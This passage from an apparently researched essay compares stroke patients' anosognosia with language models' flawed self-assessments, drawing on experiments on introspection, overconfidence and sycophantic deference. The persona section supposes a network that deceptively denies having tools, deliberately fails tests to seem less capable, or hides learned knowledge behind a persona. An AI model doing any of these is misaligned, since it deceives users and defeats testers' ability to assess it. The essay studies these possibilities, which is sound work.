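Zakharova has a separate argument for readers who think that even a momentary subject could introspect. People can be wrong about what they feel, for example by mistaking hunger for anger. But as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out, a person who feels hungry in the usual way can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova argues that models' self-reports lack it because they rest on evidence that could equally be about another system.

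*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) reports an experiment with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. As Zakharova describes it, the researchers had a model write something and then asked it to estimate its temperature. The model could correctly identify a low temperature, but it needed to write more text before it could identify a high one. Since the temperature had influenced the text and the text influenced the estimate, Comsa and Shanahan took a correct answer as evidence that the model could reason about its internal state.

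Zakharova objects that the model could have made the same estimate from anyone's text. A reader of a muddled paragraph about elephants may infer that the writer was anxious, and the inference works equally well if the reader wrote it. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own writing more accurately than writing by other models.

The objection also applies to many self-assessments. If Variengien is right that models form their picture of themselves from descriptions of earlier AI systems, an assistant that says "I can't browse" may be relying on evidence about a different product. Kim and Moon deliberately produced a similar mix-up when they trained models on another model's record. Mrs. M.'s mistake was different, because she was wrong about her own arm and had not confused it with anyone else's.

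But a self-assessment doesn't need this immunity to be accurate. LM recognised her paralysis by watching a video. The video could in principle have shown somebody else, but it was good evidence because it showed her. A model that reads its own test results could likewise estimate its abilities well without introspecting, as long as the results come from the same model with the same tools.

### Introspection without a subject

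The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish offer a much less demanding definition of introspection. A system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. It need not be conscious, have a first-person point of view, or persist as a subject from one conversation to the next. Comsa and Shanahan call their own, similar approach "lightweight".

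On this account, a researcher can ask whether a model represents some internal state and uses that information without first deciding who the model is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports evidence from concept injection that models can do this, but only in a limited and unreliable way. Zakharova's elephant objection is weaker here because the successful reports did not depend on the model's own earlier text.

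The temperature experiment may not meet even the lightweight standard. Kammerer and Frankish say that scientists who form beliefs about their own minds by applying a theory to data on their behaviour are not introspecting. A model that infers its temperature from its writing style seems to do much the same.

Zakharova also argues that the lightweight definition includes too much. A smart heating system can monitor every room, adjust the temperature and send reports to the owner's phone, but hardly anyone would say it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova replies that the process of monitoring might be exactly the same for both. If the thermostat readings happened to match a person's mental states closely, that person could "introspect" by looking at the display.

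This is a good reason to distinguish monitoring from introspection, but the comparison with anosognosia may need only monitoring. Bongard's robot corrected its body model after losing part of a leg, whereas anosognosic patients fail to do so after losing the use of an arm. We can say that the robot's body model was accurate without deciding whether the robot was a subject. A tester can also leave that question open for a language model, but still has to say which network, conversation or product a self-assessment is about.

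### The network behind the persona

If the assistant is a character, the network might only produce its lines, or it might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe these as opposite ends of a range. In what they call the operating system view, the network simulates the assistant neutrally and has no preference about what the assistant does, just as the laws of physics have none about what people do. In the shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop playing it.

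These views explain the false statement "I can't browse the web" differently. If the network is a neutral simulator, it produces the sentence because the character would probably say it. If it is an agent, it might have information about the search tool and produce the denial to conceal it. That would be deception, so anosognosia would be the wrong comparison.

The agent view also makes testing harder. When Ramachandran asked Mrs. M. to point with her left hand, he could take her failure as evidence of paralysis because she had no apparent reason to fake it. An agent with a reason to seem less capable could fail a test deliberately. A tester would then need other evidence, such as how the system performs when it has a reason to succeed.

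Marks and colleagues do not think the existing evidence settles the matter, but some of it counts against a strong version of the agent view. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats and left out the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem, much as a model without post-training might. If the network had stable goals of its own, signs of them might also appear outside conversations, but Marks and colleagues usually see none.

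Other results count against pure simulation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the beginning of a document on how to make anthrax, again outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. A pure predictor would probably have continued the document. In the coin-toss experiment, the assistant's preferences also affected text that was not the assistant's. Supporters of the agent view can say that the network itself has acquired these preferences, while supporters of the neutral view can say that the assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes.

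Networks trained from scratch to play chess or Go learn to pursue a goal without imitating any human character, so a network can acquire goals without a persona. But a language model has already learned to write characters who pursue goals, and adapting one of them during post-training may be easier than building a new agent. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could allow more goals to develop outside the persona, though they are unsure how large this effect will be.

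They also describe a possibility between the two extremes, in which a simple mechanism chooses the persona that answers. In their example, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, Bob would be telling the truth and Alice would never be asked, but the system as a whole would still withhold what it had learned.

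### What a false or negative answer implies

The example of Alice and Bob shows why a denial isn't enough to infer that the whole system lacks something. A user can't tell from Bob's honest "I don't know" what the network can produce as Alice. The inference is also unsafe for patients, because those who rated the examiner correctly had some information about their paralysis that their answers about themselves did not reflect.

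A tester could adapt the patients' questions for a model by asking whether it can browse the web, whether an engineer who had read its settings would say that it can, and whether another assistant with the same settings could. Different answers alone would not show hidden knowledge, because a change of wording may prompt the model to repeat different training text. The tester should therefore repeat the questions many times with the search tool on and off. If the answer about the engineer changed with the setting while the first-person answer stayed the same, the model would be using information that its ordinary self-description left out.

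Developers can also make denials more informative. Marks and colleagues discuss a model told to keep its instructions secret. They would rather train it to say that it can't disclose them than to give an untrue answer, partly because they expect that rewarding the untrue answer would make the persona more willing to lie. Training it this way would also help users tell whether the system lacks something or is withholding it.

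The other common inference, that a speaker who is wrong about one ability can be trusted about the rest, is often reasonable for patients. Marcel and colleagues found that anosognosia can be specific to the paralysis and that patients do not generally overestimate their other abilities. But the researchers also found that unawareness of the paralysis's consequences is more widespread and persistent than unawareness of the paralysis itself. A doctor who believes a patient's report of a headache should still check that patient's claim that they can climb the stairs.

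An assistant's statements about itself have less in common than a patient's because they can describe different things. "I was trained on text from the internet" describes the network, "I'm always cheerful" describes the persona, "I haven't seen your contract" describes the conversation, and "I can send emails" describes the product. Training may teach the assistant to make the first statement correctly without giving it any information about the email tool. Whether one statement is true is therefore little evidence of whether the others are.

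Errors about the same candidate may still share a cause. If an assistant wrongly denies that it can search the web because it relies on descriptions of older products, it may also wrongly deny that it can open files or run programs. A tester who finds the first error should check those claims next.

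## Holding a false belief against the evidence

The obvious way to correct a false self-assessment is to show the speaker the evidence. Doctors have been trying this with anosognosic patients for over a century. Langer and Bogousslavsky recount that many patients kept insisting they were not paralysed, or even that the arm was moving, after watching it fail to move. Some doctors had expected this demonstration to convince them. Challenging the patients could make their explanations more elaborate. Patients with anosognosia also fall more often than other stroke patients and hear about the paralysis from doctors and relatives, but this did not persuade them either.

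### How much the resistance varies

Bisiach's scale separates patients who admit the paralysis after a demonstration from those who never admit it. Beccherle and colleagues describe a similar difference. Patients with "emergent" awareness notice the problem only when they try to act. Patients with merely "intellectual" awareness can say that they have had a stroke and that strokes cause disabilities, but they still claim they can move even after trying and failing. The same patient may also admit the paralysis when asked and then deny it a few moments later.

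A belief that has survived every demonstration can disappear without any new argument. Holé and colleagues treated three patients by stimulating the balance system through the ear, including the man who shook his left hand with his right when asked to move it. All three fully acknowledged their deficits afterwards. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* describes another patient, G. B., whose score on Bisiach's scale fell from 3 to 0 after the same treatment and stayed there for two days. The stimulation gave these patients no information about their limbs, but it may have let them use evidence they already had.

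The rigidity may extend beyond beliefs about movement. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports an experiment in which people with right-hemisphere damage read two sentences that made sense together, but one was misleading by itself. They drew more wrong conclusions than other people, especially when the misleading sentence came first and they had to revise their initial interpretation.

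### Weighing a failure against a belief

Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, measured what patients learn from a failed attempt. They tested 26 people who had been paralysed on the left side by a right-hemisphere stroke within the previous four months. Eleven had anosognosia and 15 knew they were paralysed.

The researchers showed the patient an object, such as a pair of gloves or a shirt to button, and asked how well the patient could currently use it with both hands, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("extremely well"). The patient then tried for up to a minute, rated the attempt, and rated their ability to do the same thing again. Each patient did this once with an object 30 cm to the left and, after a break, once with a different object 30 cm to the right. The side mattered because many of these patients tend to neglect things on the left.

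None of the patients could do any of the tasks, so the correct rating was always 0. Before trying, the anosognosic patients rated themselves much higher than the aware patients did. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, equally well whether the object had been on the left or the right. On the last question, their new predictions stayed close to their ratings of the failed attempt when the object had been on the right, but when it had been on the left, most patients' predictions rose again and only three kept to what they had just observed. One patient said that they could put on gloves by themselves but "just could not do it now", and that it would be no problem at home.

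Kirsch and colleagues compared these predictions with a simple rule for revising a belief:

new belief = old belief + w × (evidence − old belief)

Here w is the weight the person gives to the evidence, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (accept it completely). Suppose a patient rates their ability at 8 before the attempt and their performance at 1 afterwards. If w is 0.5, the new belief is 8 + 0.5 × (1 − 8) = 4.5. If w is 0.1, it is 7.3, so the patient has seen the failure but hardly changed their mind.

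The rule is Bayesian because the weight depends on how reliable the old belief and the new evidence are. The researchers estimated it in two ways. One used the patients' stated confidence:

w = confidence in the evidence / (confidence in the evidence + confidence in the old belief)

The other version used tests of neglect and gave the evidence less weight the more severely a patient neglected the left side. For objects on the right, neither version differed significantly from what patients said. For objects on the left, the version based on neglect fitted better, and the one based on confidence differed significantly from what patients said. The severity of patients' neglect therefore predicted what they would learn better than their stated confidence did.

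The study tested 11 anosognosic patients with one attempt on each side, so its results need repeating. Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because the patients had unrealistic beliefs on both sides. But the study describes the patients' resistance more precisely than the word "denial" does. Most patients accepted that they had failed but did not revise their beliefs about what they could do in general. That can be sensible. A healthy person who once fails to button a shirt should blame the shirt or the cold, because decades of success outweigh one failure. The patients reason as if they were still healthy, although a stroke is a very good reason to give the failure more weight.

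### Models with their failures in view

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* includes an experiment that resembles the glove task repeated nine times. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested Llama, GPT and Claude models released between April 2024 and late 2025, so the newest are about a year old.

The researchers first tested the models without showing them any failures. Each model read 1,140 short Python programming tasks and, after being warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake, estimated its chance of solving each one. It attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before predicting whether it could. Every model was overconfident. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

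In the second experiment, the model acted as a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the context, and the researchers told the model in its instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. Each model went through 512 of these sequences.

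GPT-4.1 went on accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the ideal rate. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned considerably more by the end. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so learning from failure did not simply increase with general ability.

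Even the models whose profits improved had mainly become more cautious, and were only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Their stated chances of success fell much less than their acceptance rates and, on average, stayed above the true figure of 50%. Barkan, Black and Sourbut explain that the models were averse to risk, so a small drop in confidence was enough to make them decline many more contracts. This is a simpler explanation than one that likens Sonnet 3.5 to a patient who denies the paralysis but avoids using the arm.

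Eight earlier results are few enough that a model with good reason to be confident should revise its estimate only partway. In terms of the patients' rule, Sonnet 3.5 gave its failures a modest weight and GPT-4.1 gave them almost none. Variengien more recently found that models barely revised their self-assessments after testing themselves, which suggests that low weights persist in newer models.

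The third experiment used 499 longer software tasks, in which the model had to find and fix a fault in an existing program. It could take up to 70 steps, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although Barkan, Black and Sourbut had expected the estimates to improve as the model became familiar with the task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would go on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and by the later steps their estimates separated the two groups less well than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

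This is weaker evidence of resistance than the contracts provide. The model grew more confident as it worked, but nobody had shown it that it was failing, because the official tests ran only after it had submitted its work.

### Confidence after a poor performance

Healthy people can also misjudge work they have just finished, so they are a useful comparison. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots guess what 20 rough sketches depicted. Both groups first practised on five other sketches and were told the answers. They then predicted their scores, made their guesses without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. The chatbots took the test in May and June 2024.

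| | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

On average, Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, yet it was more confident afterwards than before. People's estimates of their own performance became slightly more accurate, which Cash and colleagues tentatively attribute to people remembering how the task had felt. Struggling with a sketch would have suggested to them that they might have got it wrong.

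In a trivia quiz in early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Flash again became more overconfident, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the opposite of what a patient does. It underestimated itself, predicting 14.1 correct answers out of 22 and getting 16.2, then raised its estimate to 15.1, which was closer to its actual score. People's estimates became no more accurate in the quiz. Growing confidence after failure therefore occurs in some models on some tasks. These models are also old, and reading sketches was a fairly new ability for them in 2024.

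With the sketches, as with the software tasks, no one showed the model that it had failed. Gemini's estimate shows that it did not detect its errors, but not whether it would have stood by that estimate after seeing the correct answers.

### Models that give way too easily

Many users have seen the opposite problem, in which a model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model apologises and changes it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both stubbornness and giving way in one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, though the model received advice from another model instead of an objection from a user.

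They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. Gemma chose which of two figures was the latitude of a city. It was then given another model's supposed answer and accuracy rate, and could change its own answer. The researchers had invented the other model and made its advice agree or disagree with Gemma's first answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They left the first answer visible in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

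Gemma gave up its answer after 39% of disagreements when it could see that answer, and after 85% when it couldn't. The researchers had set the difficulty so that Gemma would get about 75% of the questions right. If it changed 85 of every 100 answers, at least 60 of those must have been correct.

As with the patients, Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a belief should move. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to

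(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule allows, on average. A drop of that size would take this model to about 37%, and it would switch. Gemma gave advice that agreed with it only about 1.1 times the proper weight, so it was not merely deferring to whatever it heard.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. It raised Gemma's confidence even when there was no advice, and in that case Gemma never changed its answer. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma changed its answer as often as when it saw none, so the effect was not simply due to having an answer in the context. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers that they could see were their own.

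Anosognosic patients give too little weight to their failures, whereas Gemma gave too much weight to both disagreement and its own earlier answer. A single word such as "resistant" can't describe both of Gemma's tendencies, and which one a user sees may depend on the context. Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when it could see neither its first answer nor any advice. A user who wants an independent second opinion from a model can therefore ask again in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer or objecting to it.

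### Why giving way is not insight

A speaker who gains insight into an error changes their mind because they were wrong. Gemma's imaginary adviser disagreed with both right and wrong answers, and Gemma usually followed its advice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, which researchers call sycophancy. Training can change how readily a model gives way without much changing its knowledge, as it did in Wu and colleagues' "incapable" model.

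Models can also correct a mistake for the right reason. In another experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could do almost perfectly. The researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one and presented it as Gemma's own. Gemma changed 75% of these wrong answers but only 9% of its real ones. Here Gemma's changes did depend on whether the answer was wrong, because it could easily check.

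To tell whether a model withdraws an answer because the answer is wrong or because someone objected, a tester can raise the same objection to correct and incorrect answers. If the model withdraws both equally often, it is responding to the objection.

When a model really lowers its estimate of its own ability, its choices should also change. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions that they could decline to answer. The models declined more often when their confidence had been low. When the researchers artificially raised a confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B, it declined less often, and lowering the signal had the opposite effect. If a model concedes that it can't multiply eight-digit numbers and then confidently accepts another such problem, the concession has changed very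 little, as with the patient who had just failed with the gloves but still expected to manage at home.

### How long a correction lasts

Patients such as ED and DT can relapse after a successful video session, and ED did so while remembering what she had learned.

A model relapses for a simpler reason. The correction exists only as text in the context, and each of the 512 contract sequences started with an empty record. Whatever Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the ninth contract was gone when the next sequence began, and it had to lose money again to relearn it.

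A stored note can prevent this in a model by restoring information it would otherwise lack. A patient like ED already remembered what such a note would contain. The model still has to give the note enough weight, and GPT-4.1 hardly responded even to failures that were visible to it. The note's content also matters, because "the user said I was wrong" may preserve a mistaken objection, while "this program failed four of ten tests" records an actual result.

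### Confrontation and admission

Confronting a speaker with a false self-assessment can work, even with anosognosic patients, although the most stubborn of them resist it. A brief demonstration followed by an argument tends to fail. But most of the patients Kirsch and colleagues tested acknowledged the failed attempt, and some patients recover awareness after watching themselves on video. In their review of treatments, Kim and colleagues judge that approaches based on analysing errors or on self-observation produce more lasting gains than those designed for neglect.

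The inference fails for models too, since several made much better decisions after seeing their results. With a model, the risk is that an objection without evidence can make it abandon a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. A user who suspects a mistake should therefore supply the error message or the failed test rather than just disagree.

The other inference, that a speaker who admits the error has regained awareness, is unsafe for patients. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who repeat the same interview may learn the expected answers, and Langer and Bogousslavsky mention a patient who eventually admitted the paralysis when confronted but did not seem to believe it. The inference is even less safe for models, which may produce the same apology whether or not they were wrong. LM's admission was convincing because she still knew about her paralysis a month later. For a model,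 the equivalent evidence would be accurate predictions about new tasks of the same kind, made in a new conversation that does not include the objection. The model would have only a stored record of the results to rely on, if there is one.
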